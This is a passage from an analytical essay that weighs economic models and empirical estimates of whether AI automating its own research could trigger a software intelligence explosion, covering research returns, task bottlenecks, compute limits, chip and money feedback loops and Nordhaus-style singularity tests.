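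AI agents doing research may not have the same r as people. Cunningham and colleagues report an experiment by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People who work on this problem estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. If AI agents generally run out of ideas this quickly, an r estimated from human research is too high for them. But this was a single experiment on one task, and better agents may keep making progress for longer.

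Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the Jones equation holds at such speeds. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but during a software intelligence explosion the number of researchers might grow by several orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation has no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so with infinitely many researchers it predicts infinite progress immediately. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

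Estimates of r could also be too low. Most cover only pretraining, so they miss improvements in later training and in the tools that AI systems use. They also treat better AI as equivalent to more AI, although Chan and colleagues note that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Ho and Whitfill agree that the returns to intelligence could be very high. But they add that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r if progress were measured by intelligence.

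### Falling returns near a limit

Even if we could measure today's r perfectly, we wouldn't know how far the acceleration will go. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so r must eventually fall below 1. Some software is already close to its limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If such a program already uses half of the chip's capacity, research can make it at most twice as fast. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have a lot of room to improve.

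Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, build declining returns and an upper limit into their model, and run it many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. To estimate the limit, they asked various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then had others review the guesses. One reviewer argued there could be further fundamental improvements, so they allowed for those.

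A simple calculation shows why the distance to the limit matters. It uses the starting values from Chan and colleagues, with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months and λ − β at 0.39. It assumes this difference shrinks by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero, where r = 1 and progress stops speeding up.

| Efficiency gain before r falls to 1 | Fastest pace, compared with the start | Time taken | Time at the starting pace |
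|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 2 times | 15 months | 1.9 years |
| 1,000-fold | 4 times | 20 months | 3.8 years |
| 1 million-fold | 15 times | 21 months | 7.5 years |

In the first two rows, progress never becomes ten times as fast, even though r starts at the same value as in the 17-month estimate. The speed-up is still large in the second row, where almost four years of progress happens in less than two. The million-fold improvement in the third row takes only about a month longer than the thousand-fold improvement in the second. So the limit has a far larger effect on how much AI improves than on how soon the acceleration happens.

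Nobody knows where the limit is. One of the two authors acknowledged in a comment on the paper that their estimates of it were "especially speculative" and that the true uncertainty is much wider than in their simulations. The author accepted that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. It should also put more probability on small ones, unless there is reason to rule out a limit close to today's software.

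### Constant r and the population forecast

Assuming that r stays constant resembles the mistake in von Foerster's population forecast, and in some ways it rests on weaker evidence. His group had 24 population estimates to fit, while in most areas of AI software, researchers have only one average growth rate. A single average can't show whether r was constant even in the past. Stockfish is the main exception, and its r is probably below 1.

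The forecast also has to hold over a large change in the software, even though the time is short. For AI to reach a tenfold pace in 17 months, λ − β would have to stay the same while efficiency grew about 360-fold. By comparison, the growth rate of world population peaked and began to fall before the population had grown by a quarter from its 1960 level.

In AI's favour, efficiency has already improved a great deal without obviously slowing down. The computing power needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss has fallen 700-fold since 2019. That is between nine and ten doublings of efficiency, slightly more than the calculation requires. However, research effort grew rapidly over the same period, so steady progress is compatible with an r above or below 1.

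Chan and colleagues avoid the 1960 mistake. They say that the pace would rise tenfold if r stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck emerged, and they explain that r must eventually drop below 1. Demographers would call this conditional figure a projection. Anyone who quotes "1.5 years" without those conditions turns it into a forecast that assumes constant feedback strength. Modellers of AI also know about physical limits in advance and can include them, as Davidson and Houlden do, but they can't say when those limits will start to matter.

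### Experiments that could measure r

Ho and Whitfill think more statistical work on the existing data would add little, and that experiments would now teach us more. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how many useful improvements they find. Researchers could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones, and measure how much of the progress in software comes from better training data. If most of it does, Ho and Whitfill would consider an intelligence explosion less likely, though AI might also be able to produce better data.

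Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising the amount of labour as well, but hiring extra people for an experiment is expensive. Using AI agents instead would be cheaper, and it seems particularly worthwhile because it would measure the returns to AI labour directly rather than infer them from human research. Companies could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both, which would be cheaper still.

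Testing whether an algorithm works at the largest scale takes as much computing power as a leading company's training run, so very few organisations could run such experiments. The results would also describe AI only at its present level, and r could change later. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay doubted that such experiments were feasible or even the right approach. The commenter would rather look at the tasks that AI would have to take over and at what stops it from doing them now, such as needing too much data or failing to keep learning on the job.

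## Research tasks that AI cannot yet do

The equation for the software loop assumes that AI does all the research. Today's AI can do only part of it, and the part left to people may limit how much research speeds up. Suppose a project takes a researcher ten hours, nine of them writing and running code and one deciding what to test. If AI does the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 hours, so research speeds up about fivefold. Even if the coding took no time, the hour of deciding would remain, so research would speed up only tenfold.

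Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and economists have a version called Baumol's cost disease. Industries shrink as a share of the economy when their productivity grows quickly, so overall growth comes to depend on the industries that improve slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives an example from research. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

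The tenfold limit holds only while AI does 90 percent of the work. If AI learns to do half of the deciding, the limit rises to twentyfold. A forecaster who uses such a limit therefore needs to know how quickly AI is taking over the remaining tasks.

### How far one task can make up for another

The standard model comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones. It describes producing goods and ideas as a large set of tasks. People can do any of these tasks, but machines can do only those that have been automated.

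The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, production needs the tasks in fixed proportions, just as a car needs one engine and four wheels, and extra wheels don't help. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited work on some tasks gives unlimited output. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra work on one task helps somewhat, but every task remains essential. Economists call the scarce tasks "weak links".

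Aghion and colleagues think σ is below 1. If it were above 1, ordinary investment in machines would make growth explode, even with no further automation. They also point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated.

Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks and supplies unlimited work on them, while a fixed number of people do the rest. Research output can then rise by at most a factor of

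1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks left to people | Largest possible gain if σ = 0 | Largest possible gain if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 million |

The gains in the first column come from people changing jobs. Once AI does the coding, the former coders can help decide what to test, so ten times as many people work on that task. With σ = 0.5, this shift still gives a factor of ten, and the abundance of code gives another factor of ten.

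Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, does similar calculations with σ = 0.5, assuming that a third of the research budget already goes to machines. If AI became infinitely good at 90 percent of the tasks that people now do, research could speed up by at most 225 times. If AI took over only 25 percent of those tasks, research could speed up by at most four times. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do but took over no new ones, the limit would be 2.25 times. The

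speedup therefore depends much more on how many tasks AI can do than on how well it does a few of them.

Benjamin Jones's choice of σ has some support from a study of research teams in hundreds of fields, where the median estimate was about 0.5. But that study looked at combinations of people, and AI may combine with people differently. Jones also sets the automated share by hand, which lets him work out what a given share would imply but not how fast research will speed up as the share grows.

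### Automation since 1950

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tested what would have happened if machines and workers had improved at their historical rates but the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. They found that productivity growth in American private businesses between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower.

The loss is so large because machines improved at a typical task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did. Each time a machine took over a task, performance on that task began to improve at the faster rate. By the paper's measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Someone in 1950 who predicted that machines would get much better but take over no more tasks would have missed most of the growth that followed.

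The 87 percent is a rough figure. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines were doing in each year. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, their lower estimate of the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The result also depends on σ, which they set at 0.3. With σ = 0.1, the lost growth is 57 percent.

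Their forecasts also show how much it matters to hold everything else fixed. They first imagine that AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a third of the economy, roughly all the work that people could do remotely on a computer. If nothing else changes, output rises by less than a fifth. They call this a static exercise, and then build a dynamic model in which new ideas and automation each lead to more of the other.

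In the dynamic model, growth accelerates for at least 50 years. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth still reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. In the slower case, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3 percent of them. Present growth rates are therefore very weak evidence about whether the last tasks can be automated.

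Both scenarios base their pace of automation on earlier machines, most of which did one narrow job. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that AI will be much more general and so will take over tasks sooner. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, far above Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies. Both sides can accept that weak links exist and still disagree about how long they will last.

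### Tadepalli's two conditions

Aghion and colleagues had already modeled a growing share of automated tasks. In one version of their model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. A fixed number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as an exponentially growing research staff. This produces steady exponential growth but no explosion, because the rate of automation stays the same however good AI becomes.

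Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the pace of automation depend on AI progress. The model starts from the equation behind the software loop, but replaces research labour with total research output, R:

dA/dt = δR^λA^(1−β)

Here A stands for the overall level of AI technology. People and AI both contribute to R, and the numbers of people and chips stay fixed. Better technology helps in two ways:

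- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. When A rises by 1 percent, the share left to people falls by μ percent.
- **Efficiency** is how much work each chip supplies on the tasks AI can do. When A rises by 1 percent, this rises by η percent.

Tadepalli treats doing a task better as equivalent to doing more of it, so an AI that writes better code counts as more efficient in this model. Capability increases only when AI can do a task that it couldn't do before.

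The example of a hypothetical company with 100 human researchers and σ = 0.5 shows why both are necessary. The table gives the company's research output, calculated with Tadepalli's formula, as the number of people who could produce the same amount without AI.

| AI labour, in researcher-equivalents | AI can do 90% of tasks | AI can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,500 | 10,100 |
| 100,000 | 9,300 | 92,600 |

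Making AI ten times as efficient raises output by only about 70 percent, because the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. Increasing the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 percent raises output by only about 80 percent, because the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. Doing both raises output 17-fold.

More generally, two ceilings limit research output. It can't exceed the combined labour of people and AI, and it can't exceed what people make possible by doing the tasks AI can't do. Whichever ceiling rises more slowly eventually sets the pace. For progress to keep accelerating, both must rise fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

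Efficiency condition: λη/β > 1

Capability condition: λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

Tadepalli calls the left-hand sides the efficiency returns and the capability returns. If A measures efficiency directly, η is 1 and the first condition becomes r > 1, the condition for the software loop. The second condition is new, and it is easier to meet when σ is closer to 1, because the tasks people do are then less of a bottleneck.

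If both conditions hold, the model reaches infinity at a finite date, even though people always have some tasks left. An explosion therefore doesn't require complete automation, as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks quickly enough. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough.

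### From time horizons to automated work

Tadepalli estimates both returns by dividing one growth rate by another, as in earlier estimates of r. In the baseline, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. That is 1.33 doublings of efficiency for every 1.24 doublings of staff, so the efficiency returns are 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

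Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank research tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and assume that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.
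2. Estimate how research hours divide between short and long tasks. In METR's set of tasks, the pattern above four hours implies that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work still left to people.
3. Measure how fast the horizon grows. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, but Tadepalli credits only 46 percent of this growth to better software, because the model holds computing power fixed.
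4. Calculate how much this relieves the human bottleneck. With σ = 0.61, the ceiling set by people's tasks rises almost 20-fold a year, or 4.28 doublings. Dividing by the 1.24 doublings of research staff gives capability returns of 3.45.

The 95 percent interval for the capability returns is 0.60 to 8.22, so it too includes values below 1. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. In 49 percent of them, both conditions held, which means an explosion. Only the capability condition held in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition held in 7 percent, and neither held in the remaining 7 percent.

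Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The simulations show more reliably that efficiency is usually the tighter limit, since it had the lower returns in 80 percent of them. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

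### Which assumptions carry the result

The efficiency estimate is so close to 1 that small choices can move it across the threshold. It averages four measurements, with half the weight on the falling cost of running openly available models that reach a given score on a science test. Another measurement counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, and puts efficiency growth at just 9 percent a year. Omitting it and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise the efficiency returns to about 1.26. Counting computing power for experiments as part of research effort would lower them to 0.80.

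The capability estimate can tolerate a larger error, but it rests on weaker data. Its key figure, for how much work lies in long tasks, comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. The best AI's time horizon was approaching that length in early 2026, so Tadepalli's model extrapolates to tasks longer than any in its data just as AI is starting to reach them.

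If Tadepalli fits the same pattern to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the time horizon automates only 30 percent of the remaining work, and the capability returns would be about 1.4. With the original automation rate but a σ of 0, meaning that AI's work could not make up for people's work at all, they would be about 1.3. The condition still holds with either pessimistic value alone, but both together would lower the returns to about 0.5.

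I think the biggest assumption is that length is the only thing that makes a task hard for AI.

Choosing which experiment to run may take an expert only a few minutes, yet it may be harder for AI than a day of programming. Cunningham and colleagues mention this research "taste" as a reason human labour could remain a bottleneck. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks. If AI's time horizon on METR's tasks grows quickly while its judgement improves slowly, the calculation overstates how fast people's share of the work is shrinking.

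Tadepalli also keeps μ, η, β and σ constant at every level of technology, so the criticism about assuming constant feedback strength applies here too. Like earlier estimates of r, the calculation relies on years when staff and computing power were both growing. The model includes the computing power needed to run AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments. Some omissions could instead make an explosion look less likely. For example, the model treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task.

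### Frozen shares on both sides

The argument that AI can speed up research only tenfold because people still do a tenth of the work assumes that the automated share stays fixed. In Tadepalli's model, this amounts to setting μ to zero, which rules out an explosion however efficient AI becomes. Jones and Tonetti's results suggest that the same assumption would have been badly wrong over the past 70 years.

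Sceptics have a better argument if they can show that AI will never be able to do certain essential tasks. If that prediction is right, the automated share will stop short of 100 percent and the acceleration must eventually end, though possibly very late. If people permanently kept 1 percent of the tasks, research output could still rise up to 100-fold with σ = 0, or 10,000-fold with σ = 0.5.

Proponents often make the opposite simplification and assume full automation from the start, as Forethought's equation and Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation explicitly do. With every task automated, only the efficiency condition matters. That condition held in 56 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, and both conditions held together in 49 percent. By these estimates, assuming full automation makes an explosion only slightly more likely.

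Assuming full automation from the start makes a bigger difference to the date, because it leaves out the time needed to get there. The seven-percentage-point gap also relies on time horizons measured mostly on software tasks. If AI learns to judge research ideas much more slowly than it learns to write code, the assumption would be a far more serious mistake.

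## Computing power and the money that pays for it

Even an AI that could do every research task would need chips, and the software loop holds their supply fixed. A forecast based on this loop could overestimate the speed of progress if experiments run short of chips, or underestimate it if better AI brings in money for more chips or helps design better ones.

Experiments already use most of AI companies' research computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training runs of its products, and the rest into experiments. AI systems that do research now compete with these experiments for the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

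### Can thinking replace experiments?

A researcher with few chips can plan each experiment more carefully, drop bad ideas early and test on small models. How far this makes up for the lack of chips depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between research labour and computing power rather than between tasks.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how σ affects a loop in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, labour can replace chips without limit, and progress accelerates whenever λ is larger than β, as in the plain software loop. If σ is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's share of the research budget, so the condition is harder to meet. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort, and progress could accelerate forever only if β were negative, meaning that ideas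 get easier to find as technology advances. In that case human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024. If companies had increased computing power per employee by a larger factor than the change in relative prices, σ would be above 1. The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They combine staff counts, wages and the rental price of the chips each company probably used. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research before 2025.

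This gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace computing power. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models more than they need raw computing power, and those models have grown enormously. When Whitfill and Wu count frontier-scale experiments instead, they get a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

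The same behaviour can support both answers. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a company increases its computing power per researcher from 1 unit to 30. Computing power per researcher rose by more than its price fell, which implies a σ of about 1.5. But suppose the largest training runs also became 100 times bigger. A frontier-scale experiment now costs ten times as much, and each researcher can run 30% as many as before. The number of experiments fell by much less than their price rose, which implies a σ of about 0.5.

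| Data used | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Chip prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu say that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results. The last row is a partial exception, because its σ of 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold from 2.58. It implies a ceiling on research effort, but a very high one. If labour and chips start with equal weight, unlimited labour could still raise research effort about 300-fold.

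The estimate for frontier-scale experiments has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption gives every company the same number of frontier-scale experiments every year. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that experiments used nine times as much computing as final training runs, although the two figures may define research differently.

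The estimate of 2.58 rests on better data but a less convincing model. If raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the result, but it changes it completely. Neither number should get much weight in a forecast.

### Smaller and cheaper experiments

Before this study, sceptics had to use estimates of σ from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is about 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that if this value applied to AI, and labour and chips started at equal weight, unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress at most sixfold. The maximum speed-up would be twofold with a σ of 0.5 and 32-fold with a σ of 0.83. Once progress neared its maximum speed, it would slow again because new ideas would become harder to find.

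Forethought's best reply is that research depends on how many experiments can be run, and better algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the original condition that λ must exceed β applies again.

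That works only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful. If researchers must keep testing at the frontier, the experiments grow along with the models and the saving disappears. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the previous ten years even though the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. The number of possible experiments fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips.

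This is good evidence against a strict limit, but weaker evidence that small experiments would be enough for a much faster pace, because the number of researchers was also rising and some of the gains may have come from the larger runs themselves. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most computing power to find and validate. If so, researchers confined to small experiments would mostly find the less valuable improvements.

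More recent history somewhat supports Forethought's argument. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's training suggests that a company can now improve on the best existing models without making its largest training run much bigger. If its training runs stay the same size while its stock of chips grows, the company can run more frontier-scale experiments every year.

Forethought also doubts that estimates of σ from manufacturing are a good guide to AI research. The manufacturing studies typically cover changes in the ratio of labour to capital of about a factor of two, while a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. They also tend to cover short periods, and over longer periods businesses reorganise to use whatever has become plentiful. Very fast AI researchers might reorganise in weeks.

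Forethought puts σ between about 0.83 and 1, partly because it finds a ceiling of less than tenfold implausible. That judgement comes from talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, so it is more an informed guess than a measurement. The note gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

### How AI could increase its own supply of chips

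The discussion so far has treated chips as fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, instead lets AI improve chip technology and raise output across the economy, and lets people invest part of the extra output in more chips.

Their general test collects all the feedback in a table of elasticities, M. The entry in row i and column j is the percentage by which growth in input i speeds up when input j rises by 1 percent. Inputs here include software, chip technology and the stock of chips. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result, growth accelerates if

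ρ(M) > 1

where ρ(M) is the dominant eigenvalue of the table, a single number for the combined strength of all the loops.

A simpler version follows if AI supplies the same kind of labour everywhere, tasks combine with a σ of 1, and λ is 1. Growth then explodes if

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/(sβ_A) + f_Y > 1

The symbols are:

- f_S, f_H and f_A are the shares of tasks that AI does in software research, in hardware research and in research for the rest of the economy.
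- f_Y is the share of labour tasks that AI does in producing goods and services.
- β_S, β_H and β_A measure how fast ideas get harder to find in the three kinds of research.
- s is the share of income that goes to labour.

The amount of AI labour equals software efficiency times chip performance per dollar times the money invested in chips, so small percentage gains in these three factors can be added together. When AI labour rises by 1 percent, software research effort rises by f_S percent, which eventually makes software f_S/β_S percent better. The same reasoning applies to hardware. The last two terms give the percentage increase in output, which is also the increase in money for chips if investment is a constant share of output. (Dividing by s accounts for the ordinary machines and buildings that a richer economy also buys.) If the gains add up to more than 1 percent, the initial increase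 in AI labour leads to a larger one.

The calibration sets β at about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the wider economy. Chips stand out because past research improved them so much. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, similarly report that each doubling of hardware research brought about five doublings of computing power per dollar. With s at 0.6 and the same share f automated everywhere, the sum is

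f × (1 + 5 + 0.54 + 1) = 7.54f

which passes 1 when f is about 13 percent. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, give the same threshold, and add that automating only 8 percent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

If AI does tasks only in software and hardware research, the sum is 6f, with f from software and 5f from hardware. When f is 17 percent, the sum is 0.17 + 0.85 = 1.02, so the condition holds without any money from a growing economy.

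We can infer almost nothing about when the explosion would happen from the threshold being passed so narrowly. The table shows solutions to the two research equations for a steadily accelerating path on which chip performance per dollar initially improves by 35 percent a year. In these solutions, the chip budget and the automated share stay fixed, and every new chip design comes into use immediately.

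| Share of software and hardware research that AI does | Sum | Years until the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.02 | about 830 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 83 |
| 50% | 3 | 8 |
| 100% | 6 | 3 |

Software on this path improves only about a fifth as fast as hardware, much slower than it does today, so the exact dates mean little. But the difference between centuries and a few years is real, and quoting the 13 or 17 percent without a date leaves out most of what a forecast needs. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues make the same point more cautiously, writing that output may take many decades to diverge near the threshold.

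### The six-year simulation

Their best-known simulation assumes that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. The model reaches infinity within six years.

In the simplified condition, fully automated software research contributes exactly 1, which alone would produce steady exponential growth and no singularity. The 5 percent automation elsewhere adds 0.05 × 6.54 = 0.33, most of it from hardware. With these parameters, a forecaster who held chip technology constant would predict no singularity.

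The simulation also holds some quantities fixed. It sets the automated shares in advance and keeps them constant, so it does not estimate how long full automation of software research would take. It sets σ to 1, which rules out weak links, although Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider them important. They present the six years as an illustration.

The value for hardware may also be too favourable. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* notes that the five doublings came from doubling all the inputs to hardware research, including equipment, and that doubling only the thinking would produce fewer. If β for hardware were 0.5, AI would have to do a third of software and hardware research to reach the threshold, instead of 17 percent.

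β also could not stay at 0.2 for long. The same paper estimates that chip technology could improve about a million-fold, or 20 doublings, before it reaches physical limits. If each doubling of research effort yields five doublings of performance, a 16-fold increase in hardware research would use up all 20. The strongest feedback loop in the calculation would therefore reach its limit fairly soon, and β would presumably start rising well before then.

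Chip production has more room to grow. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that making more chips could add another factor of 100,000, and capturing all the sun's energy from space could add a further factor of a billion. If robots could build everything needed for more robots and chip factories, doubling the robots would double what they can build, and any improvement in the robots would push the loop above the threshold for acceleration. The paper gives a 50 percent chance that software alone could sustain acceleration, 75 percent for software plus chip technology, and 90 percent once AI also automates chip production. These estimates leave out regulation and conflict. The 90 percent case also requires AI to automate physical work, which it will probably automate last.

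### Paying for the chips

Cunningham and colleagues point out that a single company can run the money loop without waiting for the whole economy to grow. The company earns more revenue from a better model, buys more chips, and uses them to improve its next model. This could continue even if algorithms stopped improving, provided each better model earned enough extra money.

AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to the cited estimates, but outside investors still pay for most of their spending. The number of chips they buy therefore depends on what investors expect AI to earn, and only partly on what it earns now. In line with Lucas's critique, a change in expectations could speed up or stop chip purchases even if the technology stayed the same.

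In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, also cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Gains of that size would not pay for many more years of growth in chips at today's rate.

### Power, factories and capital

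The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months. Four more years at that pace would multiply it by almost 120.

Part of this growth comes from better chips and the rest from higher spending. If performance per dollar improves by 35 percent a year, spending has to rise 2.4-fold a year to make up the difference. Spending that started at 0.5 percent of world output would reach 10 percent in a little over three years and the whole of world output in about six. Cunningham and colleagues mention the possibility that AI research will "run out of GDP" because the economy may not grow fast enough to keep paying for it.

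Electricity poses a similar problem. Even if chips did 40 percent more work per watt each year, 3.3-fold annual growth in computing power would need about 2.4 times as much electricity each year, or 31 times as much after four years. Data centres also need sites, and in the United States local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers there have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects over the last three years.

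Chip factories take years to build. If demand rises faster than factories can respond, part of the extra money goes into higher prices for the same chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model investment as becoming computing power without this delay, but they name the physical difficulty of building computing capacity as one factor that will determine how fast the feedback loops operate.

None of these limits sets a date when growth in chips must stop. AI could ease some of them, for example by designing more efficient chips or earning enough to justify the investment. But the present growth rate of 3.3-fold a year is already so high that a forecast can't simply extend it for a decade. If a feedback loop sped up that growth, it would reach the same limits sooner.

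### Nordhaus's tests

If the money loop were starting to accelerate the whole economy, economic statistics should eventually show it. Nordhaus (2015) looks for evidence of this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* His central question is again about substitution, this time how easily information technology can replace workers and other inputs to production. If it can replace them easily, investment in ever cheaper computers can speed up growth without limit, and nearly all income ends up going to the owners of capital. If computers mostly complement the other inputs, their falling price makes them a smaller part of the economy.

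Nordhaus proposed six signs of an approaching singularity:

1. Capital replaces labour easily.
2. Productivity growth rises.
3. Capital's share of income rises.
4. The amount of capital per unit of output rises, perhaps at an accelerating rate.
5. Information technology becomes a larger share of capital.
6. More productivity growth escapes the official statistics.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and he kept that conclusion when he published the paper in a journal in 2021. One reason was that productivity growth was slowing. A participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, counted seven tests. Five failed, and the other two pointed to a singularity more than 100 years away.

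A date like that comes from extending a slow trend, so critics could object that it leaves out feedback, since the early trend in a hyperbolic process is always slow compared with what follows. The failed tests are still useful evidence that no such process was visibly under way in the economy at the time.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates this work every month. It keeps three of the six signs and adds others, such as interest rates and energy use. It drops capital per unit of output because it is unclear whether a singularity would raise or lower it. Chips and machines might accumulate before they raise output much, but in an economy that runs on automated production, each unit of capital should eventually produce more.

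By July 2026, six of the twelve indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Output and productivity were growing at close to their usual rates. Electricity generation was growing slightly faster than before, and information technology's share of business equipment had recovered to its early-2000s level.

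The two strong results, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, both continue old upward trends. The lab compares recent values with where each trend stood in 2010, so a trend that continues unchanged can count as strong evidence. That choice is defensible, since an old trend might itself be part of a slow transformation, but it means that neither result is evidence of a recent break.

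These tests would probably detect a software explosion late, because a few AI companies could automate their research and make rapid progress before the effect on national output became large enough to see. The neutral readings are mainly evidence against the idea that AI is already accelerating the whole economy.

### Too fast or too slow?

Forecasters who hold computing power constant often call this cautious. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* calls its assumption of constant compute conservative. The assumption is conservative in leaving out chips that a company would otherwise have bought, but a model can also leave out the chips that experiments need, and that omission is not conservative.

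To separate the two effects, the table shows how many years efficiency takes to rise 1,024-fold in the software loop with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. The first row leaves out experiments. In the other rows, AI labour and computing power for experiments start with equal weight in research, and their supply of chips grows at the same rate. To isolate the brake, the calculation assumes that better algorithms do not reduce the computing power experiments need.

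| Role of experiments | Chips fixed | Chips grow 1.5-fold a year | Chips grow 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on research | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| σ = 1 | 10 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| σ = 0.7 | 17 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| σ = 0 | 38 | 9.5 | 4.6 |

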